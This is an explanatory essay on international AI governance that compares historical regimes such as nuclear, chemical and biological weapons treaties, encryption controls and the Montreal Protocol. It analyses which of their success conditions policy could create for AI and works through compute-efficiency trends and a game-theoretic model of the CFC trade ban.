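# Which conditions for successful AI governance deliberate policy could create

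## The conditions behind past successes, and how to tell which can be built

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and practices through which governments, companies and international bodies try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. The field is young and draws much of its thinking from earlier attempts to control dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, poison gas, germ warfare and genetic engineering. Political scientists call the arrangement that governs such a technology or problem a regime. Levy, Young and Zürn described regimes as social institutions, with both formal and informal principles, that influence the behaviour of states and their subjects. A regime often centres on a treaty, but it also includes the inspectors, the lists of restricted goods and the shared expectations.

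Scholars have compared the regimes that worked with the many that did not, and have listed conditions that made states more likely to agree on a regime, obey it and keep it. AI currently meets several of these conditions badly. How much that matters depends on whether governments could deliberately create the missing conditions or whether fixed features of the technology rule them out.

### What counts as success

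A regime can succeed in three ways: states adopt it, they obey it, and the harm falls. One can happen without the others more often than one might expect. The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 member states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of its founding members, the Soviet Union, ran a secret programme from 1973 to 1991 that employed over 50,000 people, and that the outside world learned of it from defectors. The convention failed badly on obedience, but Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, still considers it worth having, because only Syria has recently claimed to possess biological weapons and scientists could not admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can know with much certainty what states would have built without it.

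For years the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software. Vermeer (2024) judges in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that the rules very likely limited the software's global spread. But determined users got it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software firms lost market share. The deliberately weak "export-grade" versions also left security holes that lasted for decades.

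Whether a past effort counts as a success depends on the standard used. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022) counts arms control as successful when it restrains what states develop, produce, deploy or use, even if the restraint is partial or temporary. Young's *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (2011) uses a stricter standard, the degree to which a regime solves the problem that led to its creation, and notes that specialists differ substantially over how well environmental regimes meet it.

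Treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance, according to a large review discussed in Nautilus's *Do international treaties work?*. One of the reviewers told Nautilus that the team searched some 24,000 records, found 224 relevant studies and could pool the results of about 82. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, by Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, compared two large research projects on environmental regimes and found that regimes do make a difference. Both findings can be true, since a regime may change behaviour and still fall well short of its aim.

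### Five conditions that recur

Across the regimes that did restrain something, five circumstances turn up again and again.

1. Few actors can build the thing. The American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, but CNAS points out that only two parties had to agree on them.
2. Scientists agree about the danger. In the 1970s biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms halted some of their own experiments, and they resumed under restrictions that about 140 participants worked out at Asilomar, California, in 1975.
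3. Others can check compliance. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can begin a challenge inspection within 12 hours of giving notice, and the member state cannot refuse.
4. Companies gain from the rules, or at least do not lose much. The Montreal Protocol, which according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, opened a market for the substitutes that chemical firms could sell.
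5. A strong norm stands against misuse. Even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which is a real military advantage, and most states have still refrained from using it.

The list combines several comparisons, and much of the variation between them comes from differences in what they covered. CNAS compared weapons, Vermeer compared whole technologies (nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering), and Wasil and colleagues compared five agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports.

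| Condition | CNAS | Vermeer | Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | Number of states whose cooperation is necessary | High barriers to competing in development | Extra seats for technically advanced states |
| Scientific agreement | Not a separate factor | Consensus on the risks | Technical expertise inside the institution |
| Verifiability | Necessary in some form; formal inspection optional | Physical assets that governments can control | Essential |
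| Industry interest | Not a separate factor | Public-private partnership | Benefits for member states; protection of trade secrets |
| Norms | Perceived horribleness; earlier bans on similar weapons | Sustained consensus on norms | Not a separate lesson |

They disagree most sharply about verification, the gathering of evidence by which one party can judge whether another is keeping to an agreement. Wasil and colleagues consider it essential and cite the Soviet germ programme as proof. CNAS lists agreements that had no formal verification, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 protocol against gas. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had none either, perhaps because anyone could watch a battleship under construction. The two positions are closer than they look. A state needs some way of seeing what its rival does, and inspectors become necessary where the rival can work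 out of sight, as it can in a germ laboratory.

CNAS also puts heavy weight on military value, a factor missing from the five. Building on earlier lists by the legal scholars Sean Watts (six criteria) and Rebecca Crootof (eight), it groups the factors into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can comply with it, whether compliance can be checked, and how many states are needed. Military value matters most. States have largely given up gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are plainly more horrible, because nuclear weapons are decisive and gas is not. Policy can rarely change how useful a technology is to those who hold it.

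### What AI consists of

Developers train a modern AI model with a program that works through an enormous body of text, images or other data. The program gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. These numbers, called the model weights, can be stored in a file, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it and run the model on suitable machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights a company has published for anyone to download.

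Training and running large models both take a great deal of compute, a term for both the calculation and the hardware that does it. Most of that hardware is AI chips, processors specialised for this work, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A frontier developer is an organisation that can train models at or near the best capability of the day. In late 2026 these are chiefly the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are behind them, and publish the weights of many of their models.

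Vermeer finds that physical things are far easier to control than knowledge or software. Nuclear controls concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems, while encryption rules covered algorithms and code and largely failed to keep them from the people who most wanted them. AI has both kinds of component. Model weights resemble encryption software, and chips look more like uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, reports two limits to the nuclear comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and a release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

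### The hindsight problem

When compiling conditions from past successes, it is easy to mistake what a regime produced for what made it possible. The small number of nuclear-armed states, for example, helped keep the problem manageable, but it was partly the regime's doing and not just luck. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Trager credits much of this to policy, citing a partial ban on tests, an American promise to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and then the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The regime also helped produce the norm against using nuclear weapons first, which by his account took decades to emerge, and much of the verification, since inspectors could enter missile sites only because treaties let them in.

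A third factor may also explain both the condition and the success. Trager thinks the chemical and biological weapons conventions were easier to reach because some powerful countries valued those weapons less than others they already had, which also made monitoring less essential to them. An attempt to extend the norm against gas to a weapon that armies badly want would probably fail.

The cases are also few and hand-picked. Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people already propose using their governance models for AI. The five agreements that Wasil and colleagues studied were all reached, so the study cannot show what separates them from plans that failed in negotiation, such as the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The CNAS cases are more informative here because they include failures, notably the attempts to restrain submarine warfare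 and the bombing of cities. By comparing these with successes, CNAS found that total bans mostly held, while rules that permitted a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others collapsed in wartime. Even so, researchers whose work Hatz reviews acknowledge that history offers no direct counterfactuals, that the nuclear case is a sample of one, and that the surviving record may be biased.

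The uncertainty about what caused what weakens the list as an explanation of past successes, but it is also a reason to think that policymakers could create some of the conditions on it. If the non-proliferation regime helped prevent more states from getting nuclear weapons, then governments can to some extent keep the number of actors small. If a norm developed through decades of deliberate restraint and argument, then it did not have to exist at the start.

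Deliberate policy can't always create the conditions for success. Hatz summarises one account in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. On that account, the treaty strengthened a condition that already partly existed. Other attempts to create conditions have failed. In 1946 the United States made nearly everything about atomic energy secret by law, hoping to remain the only country with the bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its own three years later. A large review of treaties also found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed any potential to improve results, so many of the other clauses that drafters work hard on may have no effect.

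### Sorting the conditions, and testing the levers

One workable approach is to sort the parts of each condition by how far policy can change them. Some are fixed. A trained model is a file, for example, and no law will make files hard to copy. Others change slowly, because policy influences them but so do markets, rival governments and the technology itself. The cost of a fabrication plant keeps chip-making concentrated in a few places, while the US and Chinese governments are both pushing to expand production at home. The rest are buildable, meaning that governments or other actors can create them on purpose, as they can a standing panel of experts on AI risk. A single condition usually includes more than one of these kinds. In verification, for example, nobody can tell from outside whether a missile runs sophisticated or crude software, and that will not change, but engineers can change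 what a chip records about its own use.

Six policy tools are the main candidates for creating the missing conditions. Export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad, could affect the number of capable actors. Scientific assessment, in which appointed experts state what is known, how surely, and where they disagree, could affect agreement about the danger. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions inside chips or data-centre equipment that report on or limit their use, could make checking possible. Liability (a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused) and government purchasing change what companies stand to gain. The last tool is cultivating taboos, which are norms so strong that people treat breaking them as unthinkable whatever the advantage.

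It helps to know who can create each of these conditions. A single government can license exports or change its purchasing rules next year, but checks inside a rival's data centres need the rival's consent. Scientists can also act before any government does, as they did at Asilomar.

Lead time, the time between deciding to use a lever and having the condition it is meant to create, is a harder problem because diplomacy is slow compared with AI development. CNAS counts seventeen separate years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss arms control, with modest results. In December 2021, after eight years of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, delegates barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion.

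It also matters how a policy can fail after it is adopted. A party may withdraw, as the United States did from the Iran nuclear deal two years after it took effect. A single member may block changes, as Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-state export-control group that decides by consensus. Technology can also fall outside an agreement's wording. The Hague delegates of 1899 banned gas in projectiles but overlooked gas released from canisters, which Germany then used in the First World War. Rosenthal and Stern, in a chapter excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, distinguish tools that limit what a state can do from tools that alter what it wants. They call secrecy and denial "waning assets" because other countries industrialise and information spreads. Some policies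 can even undermine their own aims. CNAS warned in 2022 that export controls on key points in the chip supply chain might keep the technology in few hands, or might drive the countries cut off from it to build their own industry.

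## Features of AI that governance policy cannot plausibly alter

People who doubt that governments can control AI usually point to five features of the technology. Anyone can copy a model's weights. The same model can do civilian and military work. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. The expected commercial and military gains are very large. An outside observer can tell little about what a piece of software is for. No law will change the core of any of these features, but governments and companies decide other parts of each, and it is easy to mistake those parts for fixed ones.

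### Copying

A file of model weights costs almost nothing to copy, and the copy works as well as the original. Stealing a copy leaves the original in place, so the owner may never learn of the theft, whereas the owner of stolen uranium can notice that it is gone. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe algorithms and data, the other non-physical ingredients of AI, as easy to copy, share and steal. They add that laws against spreading software conflict with free-speech protections in the United States because software resembles speech.

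Copying matters so much because far more people can afford to run a model than to train one. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the cost of the computing power needed to train a frontier model at around $100 million in 2024, while a single use of a finished model may cost a few cents.

Policy can affect whether a model's weights get out in the first place. A developer can keep them on guarded servers and let customers query the model without receiving a copy. Governments can set security standards for those servers and regulate a company's decision to publish the weights. Vermeer considers secrecy rules and intellectual property law necessary for governing non-physical assets, though rarely sufficient. They also work only before the weights get out, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Policy can delay the spread of a model's abilities, but the delay is less useful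 if open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones.

### One technology for civilian and military use

AI tools that help chemists avoid toxic molecules will also help someone who wants to find them. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, used AI to look for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates within a few hours. Some were known poisons such as the nerve agent VX, and the software predicted that many others would be far more toxic.

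The fact that AI has both civilian and military uses does not alone rule out agreement. Almost every technology has both, and states have still negotiated limits on missiles, warships and nuclear material. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two variables to explain why agreement is easier in some cases than in others.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends on the technology's physical properties, whether its military and civilian versions develop separately, whether their owners deploy them in visibly different ways, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each additional unit is cheap.

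States need closer monitoring to detect cheating on an arms control agreement when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is in use everywhere, close monitoring also exposes unrelated secrets. States can usually cope with one of these problems. An enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb, and only inspectors can establish which, but nuclear plants are isolated enough that the inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Ships are in use everywhere, but a battleship's heavy guns and armour are so distinctive that the naval powers of the 1920s could rely on their own intelligence services to monitor each other. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems a "dead zone".

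The test of the theory covered 24 weapons technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed character over time. Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only arms control agreement in any of these five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification.

The talks on anti-satellite weapons show how the two problems combine. The superpowers negotiated three times between 1978 and 1989, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. Inspections might have settled doubts about a spacecraft's purpose, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could disclose too much about American military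 and civilian activity in space.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone as well, and call the challenges "insurmountable". Any sign that a system has a military purpose is hidden in its code. AI is also becoming part of so many weapons and products that a state that let inspectors read the code might reveal much more than the agreement required.

This is a forecast from a theory, not a finding, because AI was not among the 24 technologies studied. The study also excluded components and enabling technologies such as microprocessors. Five cases is a small number, and Vaynman and Volpe say that technology constrains cooperation but does not determine it.

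Vaynman and Volpe's history of rockets also shows that a technology can become easier to limit by treaty. An attempt to freeze missile numbers in 1964 failed partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for satellites and warheads. By the early 1970s, its missiles stood in hardened silos, while its space launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known open pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed. But the superpowers had not separated the two kinds of rocket to make a treaty possible. Vaynman and Volpe also doubt that a similar separation would help much with AI, because telling military and civilian AI systems apart would still require access to their inner workings.

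Policy cannot remove the military uses of a general-purpose model, but states can still decide what a treaty forbids. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate behaviour instead of possession, and CNAS similarly thinks that a ban on all military AI is infeasible but that limits on particular uses are possible. The drawback of regulating behaviour is that violations become visible only after they happen.

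### Falling compute requirements

Developers learn to train models more efficiently, so each year they need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency improves by a factor *r* every year, a capability that needs *C* operations (single arithmetic steps) today will need *C* / *r*ᵗ after *t* years. For example, if a capability needs 10²⁶ operations today and efficiency triples every year, the capability will need 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, it will need 10²⁶ / 216, or about 4.6 × 10²³.

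| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | Time for the requirement to fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 years |
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |

Suppose a law covers every training run above 10²⁶ operations. At any of these rates, developers can soon reach the capability with a run too small for the law to cover. A cautious legislator might set the threshold at a tenth of the compute the capability needs today, and the last column shows how long this would delay the problem. After that, the regulator has to keep lowering the threshold, which subjects more and more developers to a law that nobody meant to apply to them.

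The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the newest models stay above a fixed compute threshold. Such a threshold is therefore reasonable for monitoring frontier models, but it is a poor way to contain any particular dangerous ability.

The computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls each year, but estimates of the rate vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about threefold, at which a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. It also estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a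 $100 million training run to about $1.7 million in three years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than those of earlier studies, though broadly consistent with them. Even between gains of twofold and sixfold a year, the extra time that the cautious threshold provides falls from 3.3 years to 1.3, so laws should not rely on a single estimate.

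Better algorithms have also helped small-scale developers less than an earlier, much-cited estimate implies. That estimate held that they made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tried to reproduce the gain by removing well-known improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. All the improvements tested came to less than tenfold, and others taken from the literature contributed a further factor of less than ten. A developer working at small scale therefore gained less than a hundredfold over the period, or roughly 1.5 times a year at most.

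Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more at larger scale: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer used in today's language models, and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than small developers. Their largest test models had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), so the figures for frontier scale are extrapolations.

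If efficiency gains are greatest for large training runs, dangerous abilities will reach small laboratories more slowly than the headline rates suggest. This is less reassuring about a threshold at 10²⁶ operations, because a company or state with a tenth of the leader's compute can still do runs large enough to benefit from those gains.

Governments cannot make researchers forget a better method, so the compute needed for a given capability will not go back up. How fast it will fall is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, explains most of the measured progress in efficiency. If so, slower spending on chips would also slow efficiency gains. Automation could speed them up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that improving algorithms is intellectual work that AI systems may take over fairly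 early.

### The size of the prize

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute, although three treaties look like exceptions.

- The Biological Weapons Convention gave up weapons that endangered their own users and did little that nuclear weapons could not do better. British analysts thought their extra deterrent value "negligible" next to the hydrogen bomb.
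- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when the superpowers had already largely lost interest in putting them there. It restricted deployment and left development alone.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance. Once the technology began to look workable, the United States withdrew.

Smaller states have given up more, but they could often rely on a major power's protection. Major powers have nobody comparable to rely on.

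The claim that states do not give up uniquely useful weapons is a serious warning, but it is hard to disprove. Whenever a state gives up a weapon, a sceptic can usually say that the weapon was weak or that something else did its job. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 are some evidence against the claim, because the great naval powers capped their battleships and aircraft carriers while these were still central to sea power, though a cap on tonnage falls well short of renunciation. CNAS makes a milder claim, that giving up a uniquely useful weapon is rare but "not impossible", and cites the restraint on chemical weapons, which it attributes partly to fear of retaliation in kind.

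AI has no obvious substitute, and its expected commercial value gives states a second reason to keep developing it. Policy can't remove that expectation. But the value of having more AI than a rival might change. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut warheads once each could retaliate after any attack, because one more warhead then added little. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is unknown whether the incentive to take risks with AI will fade in the same way.

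A state that does not know whether it will win an AI race has more reason to accept limits than one that expects to win, so agreement may be easier before anyone has a clear lead. Private companies still do most of the frontier work, so governments have some influence over incentives through fines and changes to how much profit companies keep.

### What an outsider can see

Nobody can see a program's purpose from outside, so a treaty partner would have to inspect the software itself, and some software loses its value when revealed. A cyber weapon is of little use once the other side knows which flaw it exploits, whereas artillery shells are just as dangerous after an inspector has counted them. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to resist such software inspections on national security grounds, as they have in the past. A developer can also train a model on fewer chips over a longer period,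 which makes the project harder to spot.

AI hardware is much easier to observe than software, and few companies make the equipment that produces AI chips. Governments can track sales, require developers to report large training runs, and perhaps have checks built into the chips. These measures can establish who is able to train a model, though not what the model is for.

### Are these features really choices?

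One could object that only the ease of copying is fixed, because it follows from the nature of digital information. Efficiency improves because companies pay people to improve it, and the potential rewards grow because investors keep funding the competition. States could change both trends by restricting some kinds of research, limiting what laboratories publish or taxing large data centres.

One historical case gives this argument some support. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a colleague, Louis Turner, not to publish the idea for a plutonium bomb, which might have appealed to Germany because it avoids the difficult work of separating isotopes. The finding that efficiency depends on compute also supports the argument, since governments could slow progress by limiting the growth of a few very large data centres, without having to police every researcher.

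*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) argues that states struggle to agree on strong rules for a new technology because they are uncertain about it and differ greatly in their capacities. Agreement becomes easier with time, but by then economies and institutions have adapted to the technology, so states are less able to change course and have less reason to. The paper's examples are nuclear power and synthetic biology. Voluntary restraint among scientists is also limited. The biologists who met at Asilomar, for instance, intended their pause to be temporary from the start.

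Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a cap on AI development could make a race worse by holding several competitors close together just short of a major advance, each with a strong reason to cheat or skimp on safety. Their argument depends on the leader pulling far enough ahead without a cap that the others would give up, which is far from certain.

The more basic difficulty is that a worldwide slowdown in research or investment would itself need the conditions it is supposed to help create: few enough participants, some way to check compliance and a shared view of the danger. A single government can slow its own companies, but it can't count on its rivals to do the same. The objection is right that the pace of progress and the size of the prize are not fixed, but a government deciding on export licences or liability rules this year still has to plan as though both will continue.

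## The Montreal Protocol: a treaty that changed what companies and states wanted

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 helped create some of the conditions for its own success. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-toxic chemicals that companies used to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow foam and clean microchips. CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where their chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

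Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty at first, and 46 countries had signed by the time it took effect on 1 January 1989. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes that these included all the major producers, among them the United States, France, Germany and Japan. By 2009 every country had ratified the treaty. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) calculates from United Nations data that world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade.

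### What was already in place

Few companies made CFCs. In the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). There was also some way to check production, since producers reported their output through a system that DuPont had helped their trade association develop. But CFCs were a commodity chemical, and if some countries cut production, companies elsewhere could take over the business. This had already happened after the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

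Scientists agreed on less before the Montreal Protocol than people now tend to remember. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone. Around 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual loss of 16%, but a few years later it lowered its estimate to 2–4%. In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, a far faster and larger loss than anyone had expected. Researchers did not establish that CFCs had caused it until March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed. In 1986, however, computer models consistently predicted that high, sustained growth in CFC emissions would eventually thin the ozone layer. That was enough to justify a limit, but not to settle how strict it should be.

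Industry mostly opposed regulation of CFCs. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to extend its limits beyond sprays, DuPont helped organise an alliance of producers and users to resist the change. Producers had begun research on substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of new regulation. A norm against CFCs had started to form in the United States, where consumers turned away from CFC sprays, but public interest faded once the sprays were gone.

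Governments had one large advantage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in an article excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, argues that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had complied. Britain, however, initially called the problem greatly exaggerated.

### DuPont's change of position

In September 1986, after defending CFCs for more than a decade, DuPont came out in favour of an international protocol to limit emissions worldwide. It maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but said it was prudent to limit them while research continued. In March 1988 the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

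DuPont said it had followed the science. In the 1970s it had promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. In June 1986 two of its scientists began a review, which found that growing production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that output should not rise. DuPont made its 1988 announcement in the same month that researchers tied the ozone hole to CFCs. Its explanation fits the 1988 decision better than the 1986 one, because in its 1986 statement DuPont still described the scientific uncertainties as large and likely to take many more years to resolve, much as it had when it opposed regulation.

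Fear of regulation at home probably mattered more in 1986. The EPA said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and the director of the industry alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. DuPont had already lost business to European competitors under a national rule, and an international rule would bind those competitors too.

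Maxwell and Briscoe add a third motive, profit. The two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, because the collapse of the spray market had left American producers with too much capacity. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Making them required sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in capital, so fewer companies could compete. Refrigerator makers could accept the higher price because the coolant was a small part of the cost of an appliance. But customers had no reason to switch while CFCs were on sale, and only governments could end those sales.

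Some people also suspect that DuPont feared liability lawsuits over skin cancer. There is less direct evidence for this motive. The 1986 statement does not mention it, but a company would be unlikely to disclose such a fear.

Profit alone can't explain the timing. Producers knew around 1980 that substitutes for CFCs would be expensive, and the high price was then a reason to abandon them. By 1986 the high price appealed to DuPont, because it now expected governments to restrict the cheaper CFCs. The ozone hole had made restrictions likely, even before anyone had proved its cause. So the scientific, regulatory and commercial explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Maxwell and Briscoe see a more general opportunity for "coalitions of 'the green and the greedy'", since a rule rarely hurts all the companies in an industry equally.

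DuPont's support had limits. The company wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA was pushing for ten. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes, and at first they accepted only a cap that allowed some growth.

Luck helped on the government side as well. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled the treaty's opponents in his own administration, according to Dugoua, who draws on the memoir of the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick. Britain's presidency of the European Community also ended, which left Germany, Denmark and Belgium, all supporters of strong controls, to lead the negotiations.

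### The expert panels

The treaty's members relied on standing groups of experts to keep reassessing the science and the available technology, and these assessments gave governments grounds for tightening the limits. Shared scientific assessment had already been useful before the treaty. DuPont had a strong interest in doubting the danger, but its scientists based their 1986 review on models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization.

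The industry engineers who staffed the technology panels knew things that a regulator could not easily find out, such as whether a factory could clean its circuit boards without CFCs and without ruining them. Since governments had already agreed to cut CFCs, the engineers could concentrate on how to replace them, and they found substitutes faster than expected. According to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site, DuPont testified in January 1990 that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". CFC production fell steeply over that decade, which suggests that the warning was much too gloomy.

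The panels were only partly responsible, because companies now had strong commercial reasons to look for substitutes themselves. To measure how much the search intensified, Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with counts for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Relative to those chemicals, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% after the treaty and articles by about 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%. Patents rose gradually rather than jumping immediately after the signing, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions until governments acted.

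Comparison with unrelated chemicals controls for general trends in research, but it cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of other events that affected only CFCs, such as the scientific findings of March 1988 and an American fee. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Congress was expected to add 60 cents to the price of each pound of CFCs, most of which then cost between 50 cents and $1.60, and to raise the fee to $2 in 1991.

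### The trade ban

Members agreed to ban trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. They also limited each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so that no country could meet its target by closing its own factories and buying CFCs abroad. Negotiators had planned to extend the ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them, but members dropped the plan after experts judged it not feasible.

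The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that the trade ban was central to the treaty's success. Members never had to impose it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett points out that the threat was credible because members would benefit from carrying it out, since the ban would keep production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

A simple example with ten identical countries shows how such a ban works. Cutting CFCs costs a country 4 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gets 10 in benefits at a cost of 4, for a net gain of 6. But a country that refuses saves 4 and loses only 1, so it is better off by 3 whatever the others do. Without a trade ban, no country cuts and all of them get 0.

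Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members, and that each lost trading partner costs a country 1. If *k* of the other nine countries are already members, a country that joins receives *k* + 1 in benefits, pays 4 and loses trade with the 9 − *k* countries still outside:

(*k* + 1) − 4 − (9 − *k*) = 2*k* − 12

A country that stays out receives *k* in benefits but loses trade with *k* members, so its net payoff is 0. Joining therefore changes its payoff by 2*k* − 12.

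| Other countries already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 |

Two outcomes are stable. Either no country joins, because the first to do so would lose 12, or every country joins and stays, because one that left would fall from 6 to 0. A country gains by joining only once more than six others are in, and past that tipping point each new member makes membership more attractive to the rest.

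A trade ban therefore makes full cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. A government that has no idea how many others will join might treat every number from zero to nine as equally likely. The average is 4.5, so it should expect to lose 3 by joining. A harsher ban does not change this expected loss. If losing a trading partner lowers a country's payoff by *t* instead of 1, joining when *k* others have joined changes its payoff by *t*(2*k* − 9) − 3, which is still −3 when *k* is 4.5. A harsher ban lowers the tipping point, but a country never gains by joining unless at least five of the other nine have joined. If *t* is less than a third, a country gains by leaving even when all the others are members.

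A minimum-participation clause deals with the risk of moving first. Suppose the treaty, including its trade ban, takes effect only when eight countries have ratified. A country then loses nothing by ratifying early, because it does not have to cut CFCs or give up trade until seven others have joined. Once the eighth ratifies, each member gets 2, and the two countries still outside can do better by joining. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) describes the Montreal Protocol's minimum level of participation as a rule of this kind.

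They also tested the idea in a laboratory experiment where players voted on whether to link trade to a contribution that benefited everyone. When a single vote could impose the link, groups tried it more often but were less likely to coordinate than when it required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Overall, groups did better under the majority rule.

There is also some evidence from the treaty itself. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used countries' ratification dates to estimate how much they influenced one another. Barrett and Dannenberg report that he found early ratifications led other countries to ratify, and that the trade restriction was the reason.

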